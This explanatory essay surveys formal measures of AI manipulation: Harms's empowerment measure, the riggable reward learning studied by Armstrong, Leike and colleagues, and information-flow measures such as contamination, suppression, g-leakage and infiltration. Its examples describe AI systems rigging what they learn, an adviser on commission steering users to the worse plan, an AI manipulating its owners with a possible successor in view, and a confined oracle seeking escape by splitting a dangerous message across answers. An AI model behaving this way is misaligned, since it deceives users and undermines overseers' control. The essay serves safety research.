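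Empowerment is the person's expected power under π minus their expected power under the null policy. Power is how much better things turn out by the person's own values when they act on those values than when they act on values drawn at random. Harms illustrates this with a queen who orders dinner. She has more power if her servants always bring what she orders than if they sometimes get it wrong. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her face, she gets what she wanted but has no power, because her order makes no difference.

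Suppose a person has an even chance of coming to care deeply about animal welfare if the AI does nothing. If the person's power is unchanged, a policy that raises the chance to 60% scores about 0.02 for manipulation, and one that raises it to 90% scores about 0.44. The score depends on how far the person's values move, not on what moves them. A year of honest discussion would score the same as brainwashing if both raised the chance to 90% and neither reduced the person's power.

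Harms acknowledges this problem and says the comparison of values may be too simple, because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse, even by talking about the history of philosophy. It could also lead an AI that had already influenced someone to brainwash them back to the values they would have had without it.

Harms later found a worse flaw in his definition of power. It subtracts one expected value from another, so an AI can raise a person's power by lowering the second value, which assumes the person's actions always match their values. An AI could do this by serving people whose actions don't match their values and ruining the world for people whose actions do, which is nearly everyone. This would count as empowering people, and the manipulation formula would add nothing for the power they had actually lost. Harms now recommends keeping the formula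 only as a cautionary tale.

### Facts, plans and values

Byrnes (2026) argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that even straightforwardly true facts can change what a person wants. If so, a comparison with the null policy would penalise an AI for telling people the truth.

Harms replied in the comments that the measure concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. An AI may change someone's plan to go to the store by telling them it's closed, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection. He still can't use the measure in his own work, on AI systems with motivations modelled on the human brain, because he doesn't know how to give such a system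 a goal as abstract as protecting terminal values.

The distinction keeps ordinary information from counting as manipulation, but the stories about pigs could also be true, so the measure still penalises some true statements. It also fails to penalise some deception. A false report that the store is closed changes only a plan. The adviser on commission does not change the user's values, since the user wants the better plan throughout. It also does not reduce the user's power relative to the baseline, because the user is right half the time when guessing without an assistant and three times in four with the adviser. The adviser's manipulation score is therefore zero.

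### Defending someone against another manipulator

Suppose a propagandist will change a person's values unless the AI intervenes. The baseline is the person's values under the null policy, which are the ones the propagandist would have given them, so an AI that protects the person moves them away from the baseline. A commenter on Harms's proposal raised this problem, and Harms agreed. He added that the AI couldn't even supply a general tool, such as a fortress, that the person might use to keep manipulators out. At the extreme, the AI might itself manipulate the person to reproduce what the propagandist would have done.

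It's also unclear what would happen if the AI did nothing for years. Harms points out that its owners would probably switch it off and build another AI, which might change their values. The first AI would then have a reason to manipulate its owners as this hypothetical successor would.

His proposed repair shortens the comparison to one minute. He supposes that in each minute the AI has a one in 10³⁰ chance of doing nothing for that minute. The baseline becomes the values the person would have after such a pause, which are close to their current values. An AI judged this way could build the fortress on request, because one minute's inaction would hardly affect the person's values.

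The short comparison makes gradual influence look almost harmless, though. In the animal welfare example, a move from 50% to 90% scored 0.44 when measured all at once. If the AI makes the same change in forty steps of one percentage point, each measured against the one before, the forty scores add up to only about 0.011. Harms suggests that some smoothing over time might help, but he hasn't worked out how.

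### What the person would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers comparing the person's conclusions with what they would eventually work out alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, a baseline that no propagandist could influence. Under this definition, an AI gives counsel if it pushes the person towards the conclusions they would reach alone, and manipulates them if it pushes them away.

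This definition handles the adviser on commission better, provided that good conditions include access to the facts about the plans. A user who reflected with those facts would choose the better plan, so the adviser who recommends B manipulates when A is better and gives counsel when B is better. But a neutral adviser who recommended the wrong plan by honest mistake would also count as a manipulator. A parent who used guilt to get a child to the right conclusion would be giving counsel, since the definition depends only on the conclusion the influence leads to.

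The larger difficulty is that reflection may have no definite result. Byrnes asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and what the baseline should be if so. He also asks what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs, and whether we would be happy with the results. An AI that followed a person's imagined conclusions might also resist correction by the actual person. He leaves open whether the idea defines manipulation or is a different goal for AI, closer to learning what people value and pursuing it.

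Convergence matters because two people who start with the same values might consider things in different orders and reach different conclusions. If the order determines the conclusion, an AI that chooses what to show someone first can also choose which conclusion counts as theirs.

One response is to average over many possible futures. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes, with low confidence, a proposal of this kind from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The AI takes an action only if the person's future selves, across all the actions the AI might have taken, would on the whole approve of it. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world filled with paperclips. The future self who saw it approves of showing it, but most of the others didn't see it. They disapprove when an honest AI tells them what the advertisement leads to, so the AI doesn't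 show it.

The average still depends on how much weight each future gets. In another of the commenter's examples, an AI could show someone one experience that would make them care more about cats relative to dogs, and no experience would do the opposite. If the futures with and without the experience count equally, the person should end up about halfway. If the experience is elaborate and the futures that contain it count for less, the person should move less. So the baseline in this proposal depends on the probabilities assigned to the AI's own actions, and the person's values don't determine those probabilities.

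### When the AI can bias what it learns from a person

An AI usually has to ask people to find out what they would conclude, and how it asks may determine their answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a system that learns its goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns which one is correct from what people tell it.

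In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and asks one parent which to be. That parent's answer decides it. The child has two policies, "ask the mother" and "ask the father". Banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1, so a child who wants a high score would rather hear "banker".

If the parents always agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks. The answer reveals a fact that was already settled, and Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some rule P(R | μ) that assigns probabilities to reward functions R in each possible world μ, such that

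P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for every history h of the agent's actions and observations. The history can only provide evidence about which world the agent is in, and the world alone determines the correct goal.

If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the goal it learns on average:

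Σ_h P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

Here e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that the agent might learn after history h. The full definition also requires this to hold from every point partway through a history. In the riggable case, the two policies give different averages, with all the weight on banker for the mother and all of it on doctor for the father.

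The incentive to rig can be strong enough to make the agent act against every goal it might learn. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it takes up. Asking her is then worse for both a banker and a doctor, but the child still asks her because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father.

An unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. Asking either parent then leads to banker half the time. But in the worlds where the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career, so no fact about those worlds fixes the answer in advance. The average doesn't show this influence, just as the overall share of users who chose B didn't change when an assistant recommended the worse plan every time.

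Armstrong and colleagues give a starker example with chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each goal still has probability 1/2, which makes the process unriggable, but the agent benefits from the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

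One user can give conflicting answers, just as two parents can. Suppose a user says "A" when the assistant asks about price and "B" when it asks about cover. An assistant that scores higher when the user chooses B will ask about cover, and it can then truthfully report that the user asked for B.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual baseline as the remedy. If we tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. With the counterfactual baseline, we tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if we hadn't turned it on. It can still put any goal in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

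They tested the idea in a small simulated grid, with money to collect on one side of the starting square and a stethoscope on the other. The father was one step away and the mother two, and the agent lost 0.1 points for every step. The counterfactual agent used a fixed default policy, "go to the mother", so the correct career was whatever she would say. The table shows each agent's true reward, judged by the mother's answer, after it had learned its best strategy.

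| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either career is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each is equally likely to say either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
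| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking. Until it asks, its learned goal is half banker and half doctor, which makes the money worth about 5 points. When the parents disagree in the known way, it makes a pointless trip to the mother, because her answer, "banker", doesn't count until the agent hears it.

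The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row, partly because the experimenters used its default policy to define the correct answer. If the default had been to visit the father, his answer would have been correct whenever the parents differed. The method stops the agent from influencing the answer, but the designers still choose which counterfactual execution supplies it.

People sometimes have good reasons to revise what they want during a conversation, and an agent tied to what they would have said without it can't take those revisions into account. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

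### Manipulation and explanation

All these baselines are attempts to allow good influence while excluding bad influence. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that there may be no useful boundary between the two. His argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any AI has a reason to influence people, either because it needs them to do something or because its goals include their states of mind. This applies to a friendly AI too, since it would at least want people to be happy.
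2. Someone who explains a difficult subject to a less knowledgeable person has to simplify, leave out details and emphasise some points over others. A clever manipulator does the same.
3. Truthfulness doesn't separate them. A speaker can manipulate people with only true statements and, by choosing the order, even while telling the whole truth.
4. The only remaining difference is that an explanation leaves the listener with a better understanding.
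5. Understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it is aiming at a particular state of mind in the listener, which is what a manipulator does.

Armstrong still sees some hope. Developers could ban extreme practices, and an AI whose values are close to ours would have less need to manipulate us.

A commenter objected that if aiming at a state of mind is manipulation, then a teacher who wants pupils to understand a subject manipulates them, which seems wrong. The commenter added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, do regard secular education as indoctrination, so we need some of our own values to say that it isn't. He also said that education tends to change values, since better understanding often makes people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He generally welcomes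 this but understands why others object.

The reply shows that a change in values can't be enough to make teaching manipulative, unless we accept that much good teaching is manipulation. But the teacher's aim can still differ from the manipulator's. A teacher can check whether a pupil can explain the case for a theory without requiring the pupil to believe it. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that AI should likewise try to make people fully understand its arguments, but not try to make them accept the conclusion. Byrnes doubts that an AI indifferent to what people end up believing would be much use.

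The commenter who raised the case of the teacher also suggested defining explanation and permitting only that, instead of listing every form of manipulation. In computer security, a system that rejects everything not on an approved list is harder to attack than one that blocks only known threats. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but he wasn't confident that anyone could define manipulation-free explanation.

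His points about simplification and truthfulness concern the content of a single conversation, and they are persuasive there, since an honest and a dishonest speaker may choose the same words. They are weaker against the relational definition, under which manipulation depends on whether the emphasis would have changed if the speaker had been selling something else.

The person whose question prompted Armstrong's argument replied that it shows only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, and that showing no specification exists is much harder. He also doubted that better understanding is enough to rule out manipulation, because true information can improve someone's beliefs and still lead them to a worse choice. He thought it plausible that an adequate specification exists, but also that it would be too complex to grasp or that "manipulation" covers several conflicting ideas.

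## Influence measured in bits

If people cannot agree on which counterfactual execution should be the baseline, one option is to measure influence with mutual information. This compares the person's choice under each possible objective with their choice averaged over all the objectives, so nobody has to decide which objective is neutral, but it requires a probability for each objective.

Mutual information builds on entropy, the average uncertainty in a variable, counted in bits:

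H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The information that the user's choice carries about the adviser's objective is the drop in the entropy of the choice once someone learns the objective:

I(θ; C) = H(C) − H(C | θ)

Suppose a tester randomly puts half of all assistants on commission, so that the objective is unrelated to which plan is better. Users choose B 50% of the time with a neutral assistant and 75% of the time with one on commission, or 62.5% overall. The entropy of the choice is 0.954 bits overall and averages 0.906 bits once the objective is known, so the mutual information between objective and choice, I(θ; C), is about 0.049 bits.

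That figure does not take into account which plan is better. If we know that, we can learn more about the commission from the choice. When B is better, everyone chooses B and the choice carries no information about θ. When A is better, only an assistant on commission sends users to B, and the choice carries 0.311 bits. The average of the two cases, I(θ; C | q), is about 0.156 bits. The gap can be much wider. If θ instead selects between the neutral assistant and one that always recommends the worse plan, I(θ; C) is 0 but I(θ; C | q) is 1 bit.

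The measure should also hold the person fixed. For the assistant that pushed cautious and adventurous users in opposite directions, the information is 0 bits across the two groups combined but 0.147 bits within each group.

Security researchers already measure leaks this way, though for programs and not people's choices. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, credits Jonathan Millen with a proof that a deterministic machine satisfies noninterference exactly when the mutual information between certain inputs and outputs is zero. Similarly, the exact form of the relational definition holds for every objective, fact and person with nonzero probability exactly when I(θ; C | q, h) is 0.

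### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, separate two kinds of damage that an attacker can do to a program's output. The program takes a trusted input from a user and an untrusted input from an attacker, and returns a trusted output. Contamination is the information about the untrusted input that ends up in the trusted output, given the trusted input:

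contamination = I(U_in; T_out | T_in)

With θ as the untrusted input, q as the trusted input and C as the trusted output, the adviser's contamination is I(θ; C | q) = 0.156 bits. In Clarkson and Schneider's model, the user supplies the trusted input and so knows it. Our user doesn't know q, so the 0.156 bits measure how much an auditor who knows q, the better plan, could learn about the commission from the user's choice.

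Suppression is the trusted information that gets lost on the way:

transmission = I(T_in; T_out)
suppression = H(T_in | T_out)

The information that reaches the user's choice and the information that is suppressed add up to the entropy of the trusted input. In the adviser example, this is 1 bit because each plan is equally likely to be better. With a neutral assistant, the whole bit reaches the user's choice. With an assistant on commission, a choice of A means that A is better, but a choice of B leaves a one-in-three chance that A is better, which is 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Users choose B three times in four, so on average 0.689 bits are suppressed and 0.311 bits reach the choice.

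Clarkson and Schneider measure how much of the loss the attacker controls by taking the largest suppression that any distribution of untrusted inputs can cause and subtracting the smallest. For the adviser, the difference is 0.689 minus 0, so the hidden objective controls all of the loss.

Three one-line programs show that contamination and suppression are different. Each program should copy the trusted bit t to its output. In the table, u is an untrusted bit, n is random noise, and "xor" flips the first bit whenever the second is 1. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

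| Output | Contamination | Suppression | Comparable adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| t and u side by side | 1 bit | 0 | Gives the right advice and adds a slogan that depends on its objective |
| t xor n | 0 | 1 bit | Has no hidden objective but guesses |
| t xor u | 1 bit | 1 bit | Is neutral or always recommends the worse plan, with equal probability |

In the last row, suppression falls from 1 bit to 0 if the attacker always sets u to 1, because anyone who knew this could reverse every answer and recover t. Clarkson and Schneider intend this result. They hold that a program that returns the right answer with its bits in reverse order has lost no information, since a knowledgeable user can undo the change. But a user who thinks the assistant is neutral has no reason to reverse its advice. If the assistant always recommends the worse plan, suppression is 0 even though every user who follows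 the advice takes the worse plan.

Clarkson and Schneider also compare a program with a specification of what it should output. Their example is a program that should add up ten numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but skips the first because of a programming error. It suppresses 1 bit, the entropy of the skipped number. An adviser that leaves out the same relevant fact whatever its objective causes a similar loss. Its contamination is 0, so only suppression measures the loss.

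Their theory also covers repetition as a remedy for noise. If a channel delivers each bit correctly more than half the time, the sender can send it three times and the receiver can take the majority, which reduces suppression. This would not help the adviser's user, because when A is better, each recommendation from an assistant on commission is right exactly half the time, and so is the majority of three. A user who understood the commission could do better by choosing A if any of the three recommendations was A. If the assistant tossed a new coin each time, this rule would mislead the user only one time in eight when A was better. If the assistant instead repeated its first answer, the rule would work no better than asking once.

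In *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs*, Chothia, Novakovic and Singh (2015) built a tool that calculates contamination and suppression for programs in a small language. A person has no source code to analyse, so a tester would have to estimate the probabilities from many people's choices.

### How many bits a message can carry

The hidden objective reaches the person only through the AI's messages, so it cannot influence the person's choice by more bits than the messages contain about it. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The proof expands the information that M and C jointly carry about θ in two ways:

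I(θ; M, C | q) = I(θ; M | q) + I(θ; C | M, q)
I(θ; M, C | q) = I(θ; C | q) + I(θ; M | C, q)

Once we know the messages and the facts, the choice tells us nothing more about the objective, so I(θ; C | M, q) is 0. Mutual information is never negative, so the last term of the second line is at least 0. Therefore

I(θ; C | q) ≤ I(θ; M | q) ≤ H(M | q) ≤ log₂(number of possible messages)

The same argument works with the person's beliefs in place of C. A recommendation of "A" or "B" can carry at most 1 bit. A 1,000-character message written in a 32-character alphabet can carry up to 5,000 bits, a bound too high to limit influence in practice.

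The information also cannot exceed the entropy of θ. If there are only two possible objectives, a year of conversation carries at most 1 bit about which one the assistant has. Information therefore doesn't add up over repeated interactions the way ε, the likelihood-ratio bound, does. Clarkson and Schneider describe a user who runs a program twice on the same untrusted input. The first run reveals the input's last bit and the second reveals its last two, so the user has learned 2 bits, not 3.

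Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that limits message length. An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants above all to escape its confinement, and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. An oracle free to say anything would choose that answer. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list L of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either would get the oracle released. For more general answers, the designers could estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than K. (Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, works through the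 oracle's reward and doesn't limit its answers.)

A short list can still be useful. If L contains 32 companies, the oracle can name the one whose shares will perform best next week, which takes 5 bits. Its reward runs from 1 if that company comes first to 0 if it comes last. To ask which of several research projects is most promising, the users could fund the oracle's suggestion and a random alternative, and reward the oracle for the difference in their results.

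The shares example also shows how much influence 5 bits can have, because investors who learn of the prediction may buy the shares and make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Limits on individual messages don't protect against dangerous combinations. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before they ask for the second. If they can't, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, because the designers judged only the 32 short messages safe and not all 1,024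 pairs. One oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about its total reward, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it care only about its next answer.

The design is safe only if every answer on the list is safe, so the length K stands in for a judgement about the answers' content. The data-processing bound is also conditional, since it covers only influence that passes through the messages. If the assistant can also book the last places on plan A or signal through the timing of its replies, M must include those actions. Andrew Critch's measure of infiltration counts information that enters a system without passing through its perceptions.

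### Towards the truth or away from it

Suppression describes what a perfectly informed reader could recover from the output. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider start instead from what an observer actually believes, which may be false. They measure how far a belief is from the truth before and after the observer sees the output, and define the information flow as the difference:

Q = D(b → truth) − D(b′ → truth)

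Here b is the belief before, b′ is the belief after, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Harms also used. When the truth is one definite fact, the formula reduces to

Q = log₂ [ b′(truth) / b(truth) ]

A positive Q means the observer now gives the truth a higher probability. Clarkson and colleagues call a negative flow misinformation.

In their example, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A, and gives B and C 1% each. The password is actually C. The attacker tries A, the program rejects it, and the attacker then gives B and C 50% each. The attacker has become less certain, so there is no information flow by a measure based on uncertainty. But the probability of the true password has gone from 1% to 50%, and Q is 5.64 bits. This is more than the 1.6 bits needed to store one of three passwords, because the attacker's initial belief was so wrong.

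In the adviser example, suppose the user starts with no idea which plan is better and believes that the assistant is right 99 times in 100. Correct advice raises the user's probability for the truth from 50% to 99%, a flow of 0.99 bits. Wrong advice lowers it from 50% to 1%, a flow of −5.64 bits. An assistant on commission gives wrong advice a quarter of the time, so the average flow is about −0.67 bits, which means that, on this measure, the user would on average be closer to the truth without any advice.

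For a user who knows exactly how the assistant on commission behaves, the average flow from the same messages is +0.31 bits, equal to the transmission found above. Disclosure therefore raises the average flow from −0.67 to +0.31 bits, even though the recommendations do not change.

Clarkson and colleagues assume that the observer is in the second position. To be cautious, they assume that an attacker knows the program's source code, which makes sense when the danger is that the attacker will learn a secret. They also prove that deterministic programs cannot produce misinformation, but their proof depends on this assumption. An assistant that always recommends the worse plan is also deterministic, and a user who trusts it loses 5.64 bits every time. A user who was completely certain of the assistant would lose infinitely many bits, so the formula needs beliefs that leave some room for error.

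The flows add up exactly over a series of messages. In the password example, a second failed guess, B, leaves the attacker certain that the password is C and adds 1 bit. The total is then 6.64 bits, which matches the rise in the attacker's confidence in C from 1% to 100%. If an assistant lowers someone's confidence in a truth from 50% to 10%, the total is −2.32 bits whether it takes one message or forty. Harms's measure, by contrast, was close to zero when the same change in values happened in small steps.

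But accuracy is separate from manipulation. An honest mistake also produces a negative flow, and a lie that happens to lead someone to the right belief produces a positive one. The measure also needs a truth to compare beliefs with. It could cover what a voter believes about a candidate's record, but not how much the voter cares about that record, because no fact settles how much they should.

### Small amounts of information, large effects

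Suppose an assistant has one of two hidden objectives with equal probability, and 44% of its users vote for a candidate under one and 56% under the other. The mutual information between the objective and a person's vote is

1 − H(0.44) ≈ 0.0104 bits

A rule that allowed 0.011 bits of influence per person would permit this, even though the assistant's objective would decide the winner if every voter used it. The figure is so low because, for small effects, the number of bits grows with the square of the shift. A shift a tenth as large, 1.2 percentage points, is only about 0.0001 bits. To keep shifts near an even split below one point, the limit would have to be about 0.00007 bits.

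No realistic experiment could enforce a limit like that. Comparing 200 participants, half under each objective, would give an estimate of about 0.004 bits on average even if the objective had no effect, because of chance differences between the two groups.

Part of the problem is that the amount of influence depends on which output is measured. The objective has about 0.01 bits of influence on each vote, but with 10,000 voters who decide independently, it determines the winner almost every time. That is nearly 1 bit of influence on the election result, so a limit on influence per person doesn't limit influence on the group.

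A single bit can also decide something catastrophic. An engineer might ask an assistant whether it is safe to restart a chemical reactor, and the answer is "yes" or "no". By the data-processing inequality, the hidden objective can carry at most 1 bit to the engineer's decision. The same limit applies to a question about whether to take an umbrella, although only the reactor decision could kill people.

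Measuring influence in bits also leaves out its direction. Measuring how much a person's own goals determine what happens to them, and calling an assistant safe if it preserves that, does not solve this problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies this quantity, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, and proves that it stays the same if someone rewires a working interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome. For example, if a thermostat's "warmer" and "cooler" buttons are swapped, the user never gets the right temperature, but a person watching the temperature could still work out which button the user pressed.

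Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find that if people would probably achieve whichever goal they had, then events must carry some information about their goals. But events can carry a lot of this information without people achieving anything. In simulations of random environments, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best situation for the person only about half the time. Measuring information about a person's goals therefore cannot replace checking whether those goals are met.

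### Worst cases and stakes

Security researchers ran into the first of these problems when they tried to protect passwords. Suppose a password is "1234" half the time and otherwise one of a billion random strings. Its entropy is about 16 bits, which sounds respectable, but an attacker who tries "1234" gets in half the time. Min-entropy leakage therefore measures how much an output improves an attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly in one try:

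min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance of a correct guess after the output / chance before)

With two equally likely objectives, an observer who sees one vote can guess the assistant's objective correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% before. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂ 1.12, or about 0.16 bits, which is about sixteen times the mutual information. When A is better, the adviser's mutual information is 0.311 bits and its min-entropy leakage is 0.585 bits. For two equally likely objectives, min-entropy leakage always equals log₂(1 + TV), so it is the total variation distance on a different scale. For small shifts, it shrinks in proportion to the shift, not to its square as mutual information does.

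Like mutual information, leakage based on how well an observer can guess the objective is close to zero when one objective is rare. If one assistant in a thousand is on commission, an observer who always guesses "neutral" is right 99.9% of the time. When A is better, seeing the user's choice raises that only to 99.95%, a leakage of about 0.0007 bits. Taking the maximum leakage over every possible probability of commission fixes this and gives 0.585 bits again. The corresponding maximum for mutual information is called the channel's capacity. When A is better, it is 0.322 bits, reached when 40% of assistants are on commission. Clarkson and Schneider expect the maximum contamination to be the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate the output, but leave the proof to future work.

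Taking the worst case removes the dependence on how common an objective is, but a decision about an umbrella still counts the same as one about a reactor. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduces g-leakage, which uses a gain function g to assign a value to each guess. The guesser is an adversary who gains from learning part of a secret or coming close to it. To apply g-leakage to advice, we can treat the user as the guesser, the better plan as the secret, and what the user gets from the choice as the gain.

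Suppose that wrongly choosing B is three times as bad as wrongly choosing A. We can represent this by giving 3 points for choosing A when A is better, 1 point for choosing B when B is better, and 0 points otherwise.

| Situation | Average points |
|---|---|
| No adviser, user always chooses A | 1.5 |
| Neutral adviser | 2 |
| Adviser on commission, user knows and responds as well as possible | 1.5 |
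| Adviser on commission, user trusts it | 1.25 |

The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the best average payoff a user can get with the advice and the best without it. It is 0.415 bits for the neutral adviser and 0 for the adviser on commission. When a user follows the advice of the adviser on commission, 0.311 bits of information about the fact still reach the user's choice, but at these stakes even the best use of that information would not raise the average payoff above what the user could get without it.

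*An Axiomatic Approach to Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) shows that, whatever the stakes, g-leakage is at most the min-entropy leakage in the worst case over prior probabilities. A yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double a well-informed user's expected gain, as long as no gains are negative. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) defines a related family of measures using the greatest factor by which an output can raise an adversary's expected gain.

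None of these measures covers the last row of the table, where the user who trusts the adviser does worse than one who ignores it. The g-leakage can never be negative, because it assumes a guesser who makes the best possible use of the output, which can include ignoring it. That assumption suits a thief with a stolen password file better than a customer who has been lied to. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone's *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* comes closer to the customer's position by combining min-entropy leakage with the belief-based measure, for attackers whose other information may be inaccurate, misleading or out of date. The harm to the trusting user is still easier to state in points than in bits. It is 0.25 points compared with no advice and 0.75 compared with neutral advice, and to calculate it we need to know how the assistant behaves, what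 the user believes about it and how bad each mistake would be.

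## Influence that bypasses the evidence

A count of bits measures how much of an AI's objective reaches a person's choice, but a true warning and an empty threat can carry the same number of bits. Many accounts of manipulation depend instead on how the influence reaches the person, and philosophers and Anthropic both describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. We can make this idea precise by asking whether the influence reaches the person through their senses or, more strictly, through evidence.

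### Influence that does not pass through the senses

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay on what separates a living system from its surroundings, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch measures influence that bypasses the senses. He divides the world at each moment into four parts. The viscera V are the system's interior, such as a person's brain. The actions A are the parts of its boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as the hands and voice. The perceptions P are the parts of the boundary that the surroundings mainly control, such as the state of the eyes and ears. The environment E is everything else.

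Infiltration is the mutual information between the environment now and the system's interior and actions at the next moment, V′ and A′, given its present interior, actions and perceptions:

infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Agg combines the values for all moments, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

Suppose a fair coin toss controls a magnetic coil hidden in a chair. If the coin lands heads, the coil sends a pulse that leaves a distinctive trace in the sitter's brain. Someone who knew everything about the sitter's brain, actions and senses still couldn't predict whether the trace would appear. Learning how the coin landed would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, so infiltration at that moment is 1 bit.

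Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user, on a screen, that plan A is full. Light from the screen changes the state of the user's eyes, and a moment later the eyes change the brain. In the first step, the screen hasn't affected the brain yet. In the second, the formula holds P, which includes the state of the eyes, fixed. Given that state, knowing what is on the screen or how many places plan A has left doesn't help predict what the brain will do. Infiltration is therefore 0 in both steps, however much the lie harms the user. Flattery, guilt and honest advice on the same screen also score 0.

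This result suits Critch's purpose of describing when a system makes its own decisions. He defines a decision rule as a rule that predicts a system's next interior and actions from only its current interior, actions and perceptions. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A gullible person who believes everything on the screen still follows a decision rule.

Infiltration also includes some influence that nobody would call manipulation, such as an anaesthetic the patient asked for, which acts on the brain without passing through the senses. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an essay that summarises Critch's, defines a boundary violation as infiltration, which would make the anaesthetic a violation. But in Critch's example, one single-celled organism opens its boundary to exchange DNA with another, and this is not a violation as long as the other's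 own decision rule also leads it to open up.

A commenter on the summary objected that knowing an attacker can get in only through the normal inputs doesn't help much. The commenter suggested that the only responsible policy against a superintelligent persuader might be to take no input at all for a very long time. The objection is hard to dispute, because an AI assistant affects people almost entirely through text, which is a normal input.

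### Where the person ends

To calculate infiltration, we need to know which parts of the world belong to the person. Critch calls his boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so once we know the blanket, learning about the inside gives us no more information about the outside.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued against this use of Markov blankets in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose each variable in a model describes a small region of space at one moment, and the grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what startles it. We have to choose the blanket before we know which way it will jump. If the blanket covers both paths,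 it encloses empty air, and if it covers neither, the grasshopper leaves it when it jumps. We could give the model a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but then we would already know what the grasshopper is and wouldn't need the blanket to find it.

John Wentworth replied that Demski had considered only blankets made by cutting through a causal graph. In general, any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent can serve as a blanket, and "the temperature at the skin" can be such a variable wherever the skin is. Demski then added a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

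Wentworth thinks agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest setup lacks a way to say where the agent is. Demski replied that variables not tied to a causal graph may lack the causal properties Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. Another commenter proposed a simplified causal model whose variables are functions of the detailed physical ones, with interventions that match at both levels.

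*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al.) objects to a related practice. Statisticians developed Markov blankets as a tool for drawing inferences within a model, but some theorists of the mind now treat them as physical boundaries. If a blanket belongs to a model, whoever builds the model influences where the boundary between person and environment falls. Suppose an assistant secretly changes an entry in a user's digital diary, and the user later acts on it. If the model treats the diary as part of the environment, the change reaches the user through their eyes and infiltration is 0. If it treats the diary as part of the user's memory, the change enters the interior directly and infiltration is positive.

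### Only through the evidence

A finer definition moves the test from the person's senses to the content of the message. Let X be the evidence that a message M carries. The evidence-only condition requires that

I(M; C | X, h) = 0

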